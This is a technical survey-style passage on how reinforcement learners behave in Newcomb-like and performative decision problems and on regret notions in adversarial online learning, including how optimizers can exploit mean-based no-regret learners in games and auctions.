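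The uniform mixture is the only ratifiable policy in this problem, so it is the only policy the agent could converge to. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax agent whose temperature falls to 0 almost surely does not converge to it either, if the agent keeps exploring and updates all actions at the same rate. The agent could converge only if the gaps between its estimates for the different actions shrank to zero. But at a low temperature, a tiny gap in the estimates becomes a much larger gap in the probabilities, which produces a still larger gap in the rewards, and this widens the gap in the estimates. Randomness in the rewards keeps the agent from staying exactly at the uniform mixture.

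Even if the policy never settles, the share of rounds the agent spends on each action might still settle. For problems with one state and exploration that fades away, Bell and colleagues prove several conditions that these shares must meet. If two actions both keep a positive share, always taking one must be as good as always taking the other. Also, if more than one action keeps a positive share, then while the agent sticks to any one of them, another must look at least as good as that one, since otherwise the agent would eventually stop switching.

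In the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, these conditions imply that an ε-greedy agent flees to Aleppo almost all the time, provided that the share of rounds it spends on each action settles and its exploration isn't concentrated in unusual periods. The two actions cannot both keep a positive share, because always fleeing is worth 5 and always staying is worth 0. Staying cannot take up nearly every round either, because an agent that almost always stays earns 10 when it tries Aleppo, and would still earn 5 if it always went there. Now and then the agent finds that staying earns 10, switches to Damascus, meets Death there and goes back to fleeing. It earns about 5 per round, while a slowly cooled softmax agent earns about 6.7.

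### Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors

One of the problems in the 2021 paper looks like a slight change to a familiar game. The agent plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. With r, p and s as the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, the three throws earn

- rock: s − 10p
- paper: r − 10s
- scissors: p − 10r

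No deterministic policy is ratifiable. If the agent always throws rock, for example, rock earns 0 and paper would earn 1. A mixture of two throws isn't ratifiable either, because one of them beats the other. With rock and paper, for instance, rock earns −10p and paper earns r. A ratifiable mixture of all three throws must give them equal rewards. Setting the rewards for rock and paper equal gives s = (r + 10p)/11, a weighted average of r and p. In the same way, the other two comparisons make r and p each a weighted average of the other two probabilities. The largest of the three probabilities can be such an average only if all three are equal, so the uniform mixture is the only ratifiable policy.

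Each throw earns 1/3 − 10/3 = −3 under that policy. Multiplying each throw's reward by its probability and adding gives the value of any policy as

V = −9(rp + ps + sr).

The sum in brackets is largest when the three probabilities are equal, so −3 is the lowest value any policy can have. Every deterministic policy has a value of 0, since two players who always make the same throw always draw. A value learner that keeps exploring could converge only to the equal-probability policy, which is the worst in the game.

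Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooled softmax agents do not converge here, but they have no proof. In five runs, the probability of throwing rock kept changing. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose an agent at the uniform mixture raises the probability of rock by a small amount δ and lowers the other two by δ/2 each. Paper's reward rises by 6δ, rock's rises by 4.5δ and scissors' falls by 10.5δ. Throwing rock more often has made it better than average, so the agent moves further from the uniform mixture, but paper now has the highest reward. In the ordinary game, where a loss gives a reward of −1, the same shift leaves rock's reward unchanged.

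They also believe, again without a proof, that an ε-greedy agent's shares never settle in this game. In five runs with ε at 0.01, the agents kept switching between throws, but at longer and longer intervals. This is probably because their estimates averaged over all past rounds, so each switch needed more new evidence than the last.

The ε-greedy agent does better by not converging. In any given round, it makes one throw with probability 0.99 and each of the other two with probability 0.005, which gives an expected reward of about −0.09. If it had converged to the ratifiable policy, it would lose 3 points a round.

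Game theorists had earlier studied a similar process called fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the average of the other's past play. If it converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it always converges in two-player zero-sum games, and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that it can cycle in other games. When the opponent in a symmetric game copies the agent's policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it. The loss-averse game is not zero-sum, so Robinson's result does not guarantee convergence there.

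### The gradient term that standard methods leave out

Policy-gradient methods such as A2C and PPO adjust the agent's probabilities directly, in the direction that seems to raise the expected reward. Bell and colleagues left them for later work, but the formulas for a single state are enough to derive how they can go wrong. Let p be the probability of the first of two actions, whose expected rewards r₁(p) and r₂(p) both depend on p. The policy is worth p · r₁(p) + (1 − p) · r₂(p), and its slope is

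[r₁(p) − r₂(p)] + [p · r₁′(p) + (1 − p) · r₂′(p)].

The first bracket compares the two actions under the current policy. The second is the policy's effect on the rewards. The standard estimator weights each reward by how changing the policy would change the probability of the action taken. On average, this gives only the first bracket. In a fixed environment, r₁′ and r₂′ are 0, so the second bracket is 0 and omitting it makes no difference.

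In Newcomb's problem, with p the probability of one-boxing, the first bracket is 10p − (10p + 5) = −5 and the second is 10. For every p, the true slope is therefore +5, while the estimated slope is −5. A learner that almost always one-boxes at first has a value just under 10, but it moves steadily towards two-boxing and ends with a value of 5. Each step lowers its value, even though the step looks like an improvement when the learner compares its two actions.

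The same split explains the result of the Tempting Button experiment, in which the environment penalises agents that would push a button if there were one. The estimated slope for pushing is +0.5 and the omitted term is −1.5. A2C ended up scoring about as low as an agent that always pushes.

In some problems the omission does no harm. In Death in Damascus, the estimated slope for staying is 10 − 20p and the true slope is 20 − 40p, so the two always have the same sign and are both 0 at p = 1/2.

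This follows from a symmetry. If the environment's reaction amounts to a second draw from the agent's own policy, and exchanging the two draws would not change the agent's payoff, then the omitted term equals the estimated one. The true slope is then exactly double the estimated slope, and the best policy is ratifiable. Both versions of Death in Damascus have this symmetry. The Coordination Game does too, although a learner there can still converge to the lower local maximum, which is always choosing b. Newcomb's problem lacks the symmetry because two-boxing when the predictor expected one-boxing pays 15, while one-boxing when he expected two-boxing pays 0. Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors also lacks it, since the corresponding payoffs are 1 and −10.

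When the first bracket is 0, the two actions earn the same under the current policy, which is the condition for a mixture to be ratifiable. A standard policy-gradient learner therefore searches for stable policies, as repeated retraining does in Mandal and colleagues' work. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) extends this to several agents that share an environment and each follow their own gradient, in games where a single function tracks what any player gains when only that player changes policy. At least one of the joint policies they reach during learning is approximately stable, but it may not be the last.

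In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) derived the full gradient for problems with many states. At each step, it adds two terms to the usual one. The first is the rate at which the reward changes with the policy. The second is the rate at which the transition probabilities change with the policy, weighted by how much better or worse than expected the agent does after the transition. Their algorithm uses all three terms.

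Each method ran for 1,000 iterations in a gridworld with 20 random seeds. The new method reached an average return of about 18, or 11 with an added bonus for randomness, while two methods designed to find stable policies barely improved.

The guarantee is weaker than the paper's claim of convergence to optimal policies suggests. For the class of environments the paper analyses most closely, the theorem allows a shortfall of about R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible size of a reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the allowed shortfall is about 10, while values can only range from −10 to 10. The gridworld results are better evidence for the method than the theorem is, but Basu and colleagues note that this gridworld is the field's only benchmark.

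The extra terms are also hard to obtain, because the agent's experience contains rewards and transitions but not the rates at which they would change with the policy. Basu and colleagues compute these rates exactly for environments whose reaction follows a known formula. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (2024) similarly separates out a reaction term for people who change their data in response to a policy. It identifies this term as the critical part to estimate, since a policy can have very many parameters, and estimates it without assuming a particular formula for the reaction.

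Chen and Huang's method compares slightly different policies and needs no such formula. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing 51% of the time is worth 7.55 and one-boxing 49% of the time is worth 7.45. Dividing the difference of 0.1 by the change in probability of 0.02 gives the true slope of +5. The method avoids policies that almost never take some action, because the gradient of its objective can grow without limit near them.

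Such comparisons work only if the environment has time to react to each policy before the agent measures the result. Suppose the predictor's expectation moves only a fraction k of the way towards the new policy in that time. The measured slope in Newcomb's problem is then 10k − 5, which has the right sign only if k is above 1/2. If k is 1/10, the slope is −4. An agent that tests new policies on people who adjust slowly could measure the results accurately and still change its policy in the wrong direction.

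### Whether reinforcement learning one-boxes

These results seem to contradict an older view that reinforcement learning agents obviously one-box because one-boxers get the money. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent that chooses whatever has worked well before ends up following evidential decision theory, which recommends one-boxing. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) also supports this view experimentally. Simple learners trained on a version of Newcomb's problem chose the equivalent of one-boxing when the predictions were accurate enough.

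In one experiment, an underwater robot has to decide whether to repair a leaking oil well while a human decides about a second leak. Repairing costs the robot 2,000 if the prediction was that the human would repair, and 4,000 if it was not. Leaving the leak costs 1,000 less in either case. Each learner ran for 10,000 steps at various levels of prediction accuracy, with results averaged over 50 runs. A SARSA agent with ε = 0.1 learned to repair when the accuracy was well above 0.75 and to leave the leak when it was well below. Near 0.75, it chose at random.

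If we count the costs as negative rewards, add 4,000 and divide by 200, the payoffs for repairing become 10 and 0 and those for leaving the leak become 15 and 5. Bell and colleagues use the same payoffs for Newcomb's problem, so the payoffs cannot explain why one paper finds that learners one-box while the other proves that they can only converge to two-boxing.

The two papers' results differ because their predictors predict different things. In the experiment by Meyer and colleagues, the prediction matches the agent's action with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.9, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 6, so a learner that records these averages one-boxes. The predictor in the NDP predicts only the agent's action probabilities. If the agent one-boxes 90% of the time, the opaque box is full 90% of the time whichever action the agent then takes, so one-boxing earns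 9 on average and two-boxing earns 14. The learner records these averages just as accurately and moves towards two-boxing.

Each result therefore holds for the kind of predictor it assumes. An agent that learns action values one-boxes if the contents of the box vary with the action it actually takes, as they also did in the experiment where an identically trained copy filled the box. Bell and colleagues consider the version that predicts the policy more realistic for AI systems, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, while someone with its source code may know the probabilities.

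Even in their version, the theorem rules out only convergence to one-boxing, and an agent can one-box nearly all the time without converging. Consider an ε-greedy agent with ε at 0.01 whose estimates are plain averages of its past rewards. While its estimate for one-boxing is higher, one-boxing earns 9.9 on average and the occasional two-boxing earns 14.9. Eventually those occasional trials raise the estimate for two-boxing above 9.9, and the agent switches to two-boxing. The opaque box is then almost always empty, so two-boxing earns only 5.1 on average. After about one round like that, the estimate falls back below 9.9 and the agent returns to one-boxing.

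By this calculation the agent one-boxes about 98% of the time and earns about 9.9 per round. It doesn't settle on two-boxing because it switches suddenly, and each time it switches to two-boxing, the process reacts and lowers the reward for it. If the agent had started out favouring two-boxing, it would have continued to, since one-boxing occasionally would have earned only 0.1. A policy-gradient learner doesn't benefit from sudden switches, because it changes its probabilities gradually and two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing at every point along the way.

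The source of the reward can also matter. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer. If the overseer sees how much money the agent made, the agent's own decision theory determines what it does. If she sees only the action, she has to estimate the money, and her method of estimating determines what the agent does. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time and the original dollar amounts, an overseer who reasons from the evidence scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. An overseer who reasons causally assumes that the action doesn't change the chance that the box is full, so she always scores two-boxing $1,000 higher. Oesterheld assumes that the agent has already formed its beliefs, and leaves open which decision theory describes current learning algorithms.

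### Learning the value of whole policies

If estimating the value of each action is the problem, an agent could estimate the value of each policy instead. In Newcomb's problem, it might try one-boxing with probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, keep an average of the rewards for each, and favour the policy with the highest average. The average for one-boxing with probability p approaches 5 + 5p, so the agent learns to always one-box. In Death in Damascus, an agent using the same procedure learns to choose each city with probability 1/2. Bell and colleagues note that most earlier work on learning in Newcomb's problem, including Oesterheld's, studies learners that assign values directly to whatever they choose, and that such learners converge to the best option they consider.

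The agent built by Aryal and colleagues scores whole policies in this way. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, it chose the optimal policy in Newcomb's problem at every predictor accuracy they tried, and the same approach was optimal in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the Coordination Game. But they gave the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The result shows that scoring policies picks the right one when the scores are correct, but not how an agent would get those scores from experience.

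Comparing policies by trying each one can take a lot of experience even in small problems. Always one-boxing gives an average reward of 10 and one-boxing 90% of the time gives 9.5, but the reward in a single round under the second policy can be anything from 0 to 15. The agent needs about 400 rounds under that policy before the gap of 0.5 is three times the typical error in its estimate of the average. With many states, there are far too many policies to try each one. An agent would have to generalise, for example with a neural network that takes a description of a policy as input and predicts its value. Bell and colleagues point to work of this kind from 2020, in settings where the environment does not react to the policy. In principle this approach avoids the failures of action values, but they say it remains to be seen whether it is practical.

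The method also assumes that the environment reacts to the policy under trial. Bell and colleagues describe an experiment in which a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning. Other drivers do not know which style it has picked, so they behave the same way on both kinds of day. The careful days have fewer accidents, which seems well worth the longer journeys. But if the manufacturer then makes every car careful, drivers learn of it and cut in more often. Journeys then take much longer than on the careful days of the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

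The car in this example compared whole driving styles, but to the drivers its policy was the daily coin toss, and each style was an action drawn from that policy. The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor knows only how often the agent picks each candidate policy. The box is then equally likely to be full whichever candidate the agent picks, so the candidate that always two-boxes earns 5 more on average than the one that always one-boxes. To measure a policy's value, the agent has to use it openly, and for long enough that others respond to it.

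## Adversaries that exploit the learning rule

An agent whose policy changes as it learns can still be predictable. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player always makes the throw that would have scored best so far in the match, and chooses rock in a tie. An opponent who knows this rule can track the same scores, predict the next throw and beat it. The player repeats rock, scissors, paper and loses every round. Any fixed throw would have broken even against the opponent's throws over each cycle of three.

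Suppose that in each of T rounds a learner takes one of k actions while an adversary assigns every action a loss between 0 and 1. The learner's external regret is its total loss minus the total loss it would have had by always taking the best single action, if the adversary had assigned the same losses.

### The cost of a deterministic rule

If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can compute its next action, then give that action a loss of 1 and every other action a loss of 0. Over T rounds, the learner loses T. Each round contains exactly one loss of 1, so the total losses of the k actions add up to T, and at least one action has a total no higher than the average, T/k. The learner's external regret is therefore at least T − T/k. With three actions and 900 rounds, the learner loses 900, while some fixed action loses at most 300.

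The proof covers every deterministic rule, including a neural network that draws its "random" numbers from a seed the adversary knows. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives a version with payoffs and applies it to "follow the leader", the rule used by the rock-paper-scissors player above. This rule is optimal when each round's payoffs are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution, so an agent could do well with it in a fixed environment and have no warning that it can fail against an adversary.

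The adversary can simulate a deterministic learner and choose all the losses before the first round, without observing the learner's play. An adversary that fixes its losses in advance is called oblivious, while an adaptive adversary may choose losses that depend on the learner's past actions.

### What random draws achieve

The exponential weights algorithm avoids this failure. Every action starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the learner multiplies each action's weight by (1 + ε)^p, where ε is a small learning rate and p is the action's payoff, defined as 1 minus its loss in that round. The learner then draws its next action with probabilities proportional to the weights.

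To see why this works, consider the sum of the weights, which starts at k. In a round where the learner's expected payoff is g, the sum grows by a factor of at most 1 + εg, so it can become large only if the learner earns a lot. But an action with a total payoff of G has a weight of (1 + ε) to the power G, and the sum is at least as large as this one weight. Taking logarithms gives

G · ln(1 + ε) ≤ ln k + ε · (the learner's expected total payoff).

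The learner's expected total therefore falls short of the best action's by at most εT + (ln k)/ε. The first term accounts for reward lost by reacting too strongly to each round, and the second for learning slowly. Setting ε to √(ln k / T) makes them equal and gives a bound of 2√(T ln k).

With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the expected external regret is at most about 210, while a deterministic learner's can be 6,667 or more. Learners whose external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds are called no-regret learners, because their average regret per round tends to zero.

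The adversary may still know the learner's rule and its probabilities, but not which action the learner will draw. It can put the loss on the most likely action, but while the probabilities are nearly equal, the learner incurs that loss in only about one round in k, where k is the number of actions. To make the learner more predictable, the adversary has to let one action do much better than the others, and the learner then benefits from choosing that action.

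In rock-paper-scissors, payoffs range from −1 to 1, which doubles the bound to about 420 points over 10,000 rounds. The scores of the three fixed throws always sum to zero, so at least one is not negative. The learner therefore loses at most about 420 points on average, or 0.042 per round, to an opponent who knows everything except its random draws. Against someone who always throws scissors, it wins at least 9,580. Uniform play would average 0 in both matches. McCracken and Bowling's safe method has a much smaller worst-case loss, about 10 points in a match this long, but its gains depend on how well it models the opponent.

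A learner can also add randomness by giving each action a random bonus and then following the leader, the action with the highest total so far. Hartline explains this method by imagining a player who sees each round's payoffs before choosing and takes the action that will lead after the round. This player does at least as well as the best fixed action. A real player can only take the action that leads before the round, so the two players' choices differ only when the round changes the leader. Random bonuses spread out the totals, so this seldom happens. If the learner keeps the same bonuses for the whole match, an adversary who watches its choices can narrow down what they are, so against an adaptive adversary the learner should draw new bonuses every round.

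Often a learner observes only the loss of the action it took. The standard algorithm for this case is EXP3, a version of exponential weights. It divides each observed loss by the probability of taking that action, so its loss estimates are correct on average. Its external regret is also of order √T, with a larger constant.

### When external regret misleads

If the adversary's losses depend on the learner's past actions, external regret compares the learner's loss with a loss that could not have occurred. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) describe this comparison loss as that of a player who secretly plays one sequence of actions while the adversary reacts to another.

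They let the loss in round t be a function f_t of all the learner's actions so far. With X₁, X₂ and so on as the learner's actions, the two definitions are

external regret = E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min over y of E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y)],

policy regret = E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

External regret replaces only the learner's current action with y, while policy regret also replaces all the earlier actions, so it accounts for how the adversary would have reacted to a learner who always took y. The two are equal against an oblivious adversary, because the losses it sets don't depend on the learner's earlier actions.

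They can differ completely in the repeated Newcomb's problem, where the predictor always expects the agent to repeat its last choice. The full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5. The amounts per round after the first are as follows.

| Learner | Earns | Best fixed choice, same predictions | Best fixed choice, counting the reaction | External regret | Policy regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
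| Always one-boxes | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Always two-boxes | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The learner with no external regret earns half as much as the other. A learner can reduce its external regret either by doing well or by making the alternatives do badly. Arora and colleagues give the example of an adversary that always responds to a particular action by setting every loss in the next round to 1. A learner that keeps taking this action has almost no external regret, because no other action would lower its loss in any round after the first.

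Their first theorem uses an adversary that can penalize the learner in every later round for its first action. Let y be an action that the learner takes in the first round with probability p > 0. Every action has a loss of 0 in the first round. If the learner took y in that round, every action has a loss of 1 in every later round. Otherwise, every action has a loss of 0. The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), but it would have had no loss if it had always taken some other action, so its policy regret is linear in T. Its external regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in each round.

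The adversary can choose the learner's most likely first move as y, which makes p at least 1/k. So no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary, because the learner has no information before its first move and cannot recover afterwards. Arora and colleagues relate this to a 2008 result by Ryabko and Hutter, who proved that an agent can eventually learn to do well in environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes.

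Their other example targets EXP3 specifically. EXP3's past actions and losses fully determine its probabilities, so an adversary who sees them can compute the probabilities too. The adversary could then set each arm's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will pull it. EXP3 would shift probability away from the arm it is most likely to pull, because that arm has the highest loss, and its probabilities would approach an even split. With two arms, its expected loss would be at least 1/2 in every round, or at least 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

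A player who pulled one arm forever would do far better than EXP3. The adversary would still set the losses by computing what EXP3 would do after the same history. EXP3 would soon abandon an arm that kept producing losses, so the computed probability of that arm would fall, and its loss would fall too. In a simple version of EXP3 with a learning rate of 0.01, each pull lowers the arm's weight by about 1%, and the player's total loss over the 10,000 rounds is only about 70. EXP3's external regret still stays low, because neither arm does much better than EXP3 on the losses that occurred when EXP3 played.

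### Adversaries that forget

Learning becomes possible again if the adversary's memory is limited. An adversary has memory m if the losses it assigns depend only on the learner's current action and the m actions before it. The predictor that expects the learner to repeat its last action has memory 1. So does an adversary that adds a penalty, such as a trading fee, when the learner switches actions.

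Arora and colleagues use a technique called mini-batching to turn a learner with low external regret into one with low policy regret against such adversaries. The learner draws an action, takes it for a block of τ rounds, and then updates once on the block's average loss. In the repeated Newcomb's problem with blocks of 100, a two-boxing block that follows a one-boxing block earns 15 once and 5 in the other 99 rounds, an average of 5.1. A one-boxing block that follows a two-boxing block averages 9.9. The learner's feedback now favors one-boxing, because each block is long enough to include the predictor's response.

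The proof compares the learner with a player who always takes some action y. Suppose τ is larger than m, and consider a block in which the learner takes y. After the first m rounds, the adversary remembers nothing but y, so the losses are the same as if the learner had always taken it. The first m rounds of each block can add at most m to the regret. If the original algorithm has external regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

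τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer blocks reduce the second term, which comes from the adversary's memory, but leave the learner with fewer updates. For an algorithm such as EXP3, with R(J) of order √J, the best block length is of order T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). At this rate, halving the average regret takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times at the usual rate of √T.

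The learner does not have to know m, but the guarantee gets weaker as m grows. For EXP3 with two arms and an adversary that remembers ten rounds, the main term of the bound exceeds T until T reaches about 13,000 rounds. A learner that knows m can reduce its effect on the bound by ignoring the first m losses in each block.

Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better rate was possible. Dekel and co-workers showed in 2014 that it is generally not possible when the learner sees only its own losses and is penalized for switching actions. Feng and Loh (2018), in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*, then proved a lower bound of T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, for learners who see the losses of all actions. Their adversary remembers only one past action. It penalizes switching and delays the rest of the loss, so the learner's loss in each round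 depends on its action in the previous round. If the adversary only penalizes switching, a learner who sees all the losses can still achieve a rate of √T.

Low policy regret does not guarantee low external regret either. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, construct an example in which the payoff depends on the learner's last three actions:

- 1/2 if all three are the same;
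- 1 if the two previous actions were the same and the current one is different;
- 0 if the two previous actions were different from each other.

A learner that never changes its action earns 1/2 per round, the most it can earn in the long run, so it has no policy regret. But its external regret is 1/2 per round, because switching in any single round would have earned 1. A learner can keep both kinds of regret low with these payoffs, although Arora and colleagues conclude that none can. For example, a learner with two actions, a and b, can repeat the pattern a, a, b, b. It also averages 1/2 per round, while always choosing a, or always choosing b, would have averaged only 3/8 with the history unchanged.

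They argue that a self-interested opponent is unlikely to react this way. If both players in a repeated game use no-regret algorithms whose probabilities change only slightly in response to the last few moves, such as EXP3 and exponential weights, then both also have low policy regret. But their definition of policy regret counts only the opponent's reactions to the most recent moves, and the result does not cover an opponent who plans around the learner's algorithm.

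### Faster learning when the reaction follows a fixed rule

The T^(2/3) lower bounds rely on losses that can also change from round to round for reasons unrelated to the learner. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains policy regret of order √T by assuming that the adversary's response follows a fixed rule. The setting is otherwise harder than a bandit because two players act over many episodes in an environment whose state they cannot see directly, and the adversary reacts to the learner's last m policies, not just its last m actions.

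The result depends on four main assumptions:

- the same policies from the learner always produce the same response, however late in the match they occur;
- the response changes smoothly as the learner's policy changes;
- short sequences of observations contain enough information to tell different possible environments apart;
- the true environment and the true response rule are among the models the learner considers, an assumption known as realizability.

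The learner divides the match into epochs. At the start of each, it finds all the models that fit the data so far about as well as the best one. Among these it picks the model that predicts the highest reward for some policy, and it uses that policy for the epoch. It discards the first m − 1 episodes of the epoch, during which the adversary is still reacting to earlier policies. The maximum number of episodes after that doubles from one epoch to the next (2, 4, 8 and so on), but the learner ends an epoch early if the new data contradict the chosen model. Without this check, a badly chosen policy could remain in use for a constant fraction of the match.

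Like mini-batching, the 2026 algorithm keeps a policy in place until the adversary has adjusted, but it also learns a model of how the adversary reacts and can use data from one policy to predict the response to another. Arora shows that the √T regret rate cannot be improved even if the adversary always makes the same move, because an ordinary bandit problem can be written as a game of this kind.

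The assumptions exclude some of the adversaries discussed so far. An opponent who plays a best response in rock-paper-scissors violates smoothness, because her reply can change abruptly. The adversary that punishes the first move forever is excluded because it has unlimited memory. The constants can also be very large. Suppose there are ten hidden states, three actions and ten possible observations for each player, and the learner needs sequences of two observations to tell environments apart. The estimated complexity of the environment is then at least nine million, and the bound is uninformative until the number of episodes exceeds that.

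### Luring a no-regret learner

An opponent in a game usually wants to earn as much as possible, not to cause the learner regret. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) calls such an opponent the optimizer and studies how much she can earn from a learner whose algorithm she understands. The benchmark is the commitment value, the most she could earn if she announced a mixed policy and the learner played a best response to it. She can earn essentially this much from any no-regret learner by using the same mixed policy in every round, because the learner then faces a fixed environment and learns the best response to it.

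An adversary can earn more from some learners by changing her policy during the match. The vulnerable learners are mean-based, meaning they almost never take an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the leading action. Exponential weights, EXP3 and follow the leader with random bonuses are all mean-based.

Deng and colleagues prove this with a game in which the learner has three actions and the optimizer has two. In the version below, each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first and the learner's second.

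| | Left | Mid | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but she cannot profit from this by committing to a policy. If she plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and she loses 2. If she plays Bottom half the time or less, she earns at most 0 whether the learner plays Left or Right. The commitment value is therefore 0.

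Now suppose she plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that takes the action with the highest total so far.

| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Learner's totals for Left, Mid, Right at the end | Optimizer earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

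During the first half, Mid builds up a total of −500. In the second half it is the best action in every round, but its total only gets back to 0 at the end. Until then the learner plays Right, and the optimizer earns 2 per round. She earns 900 points in total, while commitment would have earned her nothing. The same plan works against a learner using exponential weights, which moves between actions more gradually, and Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer's average approaches 1 point per round as the match gets longer and the 0.1 gets smaller.

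The learner earned 50 points with Left, lost them, and then earned 0 with Right, for a total of 0. The best fixed action would also have earned 0, so the learner's external regret is zero. But it could have earned another 450 points by playing Mid in the rounds where it played Right.

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, had already found the same weakness in auctions. In their example, a seller offers one item per round to a single buyer. The item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest. The best fixed price earns the seller 0.25 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. Instead, the seller gives the buyer the item whenever the buyer bids 1, charging nothing for the first 600 rounds and 1 after that.

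A mean-based buyer learns separately for each of the three values. When the item is worth 1/2, bidding 1 gains 1/2 in each free round and loses 1/2 in each later one, so the buyer's total gain stays positive until the end and it keeps bidding 1. When the item is worth 1/4, the total stays positive only until round 800, and the buyer then stops bidding 1. The seller earns 200 between rounds 601 and 800, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 in the last 400 rounds, when the buyer buys half the time. The seller's total revenue of 400 is a third more than the best fixed price earns.

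The seller can collect nearly the full value of the items, 600 here, by offering more bids, each with its own period of low prices followed by high ones. The seller doesn't have to know which mean-based algorithm the buyer uses or how often each value occurs. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to several buyers who compete for the item.

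Braverman and colleagues argue that continuing to pay 1 for something worth 1/2 is obviously foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan, since the buyer cannot tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary. The full scheme depends on the buyer being willing to bid more than the item is worth. Bidding above one's value never helps in common auction formats, so a buyer can rule it out from the start. Against such a buyer, the seller can still earn more than with a fixed price by gradually lowering the minimum bid, and makes 350 in the example.

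It is less clear how often this happens in real auctions. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of Bing advertisers, most of whom bid in a way consistent with no-regret learning. This does not show that they were mean-based learners, and other kinds of learners are harder to exploit.

### Learning without swap regret

Swap regret measures the kind of gain that the learner in the three-action game missed. It is the most a learner could have gained by choosing a replacement for each action and playing it in every round where it took the original action. The replacements can differ between actions, but the opponent's moves stay the same. A learner is said to have no swap regret if this gain grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

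Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer facing a learner with no swap regret earns no more than the commitment value, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round. In the rounds where the learner played some action b, the frequencies of the optimizer's moves form a mixed policy. Since the learner has no swap regret, b must be close to a best response to that policy. The optimizer could therefore have committed to the same policy and received about what she earned in those rounds, so her average there is at most about the commitment value. The same bound holds for every action the learner uses often enough to matter, so it holds for the whole match.

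In the three-action game, a learner of this kind would keep a separate record of the rounds in which it played Right. The optimizer played Bottom in all of those rounds, so the record favours Mid straight away, unaffected by the 500 rounds of Top. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build such a learner from any no-regret algorithm by running one copy for each action, with each copy responsible for the rounds in which the learner takes that action.

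Ordinary no-regret learning is enough in two cases. If the learner has only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret, because the gain from swapping the two actions equals the gain from always taking the first plus the gain from always taking the second. In a zero-sum game, a no-regret learner earns at least its guaranteed payoff on average. The optimizer therefore can't average more than the value of the game, which is why exponential weights was safe in rock-paper-scissors.

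According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), low swap regret is also necessary, in a precise sense, for this protection. The learner does not need to know what the optimizer wants. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) also does not require this knowledge, and it studies several learners who face one optimizer.

A learner can have no swap regret and still do poorly. In the repeated Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing has no swap regret, because one-boxing under the same predictions would earn less. Yet always one-boxing would earn twice as much as always two-boxing. Swap regret, like external regret, is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed. Keeping it low limits what an opponent can gain by leading the learner into bad positions, but swap regret does not count what the learner could gain by giving the opponent a reason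 to behave differently.

The protection can also take a long time to take effect. Hartline gives a game with a commitment value of 0 in which the optimizer earns 1 whenever she plays Up and the learner plays Left. Against Up, the learner earns slightly more from Right than from Left, say 0.01 more. A learner with an average swap regret of 0.01 per round can therefore play Left against Up in every round, which earns the optimizer 1 each time. The optimizer's advantage disappears only once the learner's average regret is far below 0.01.

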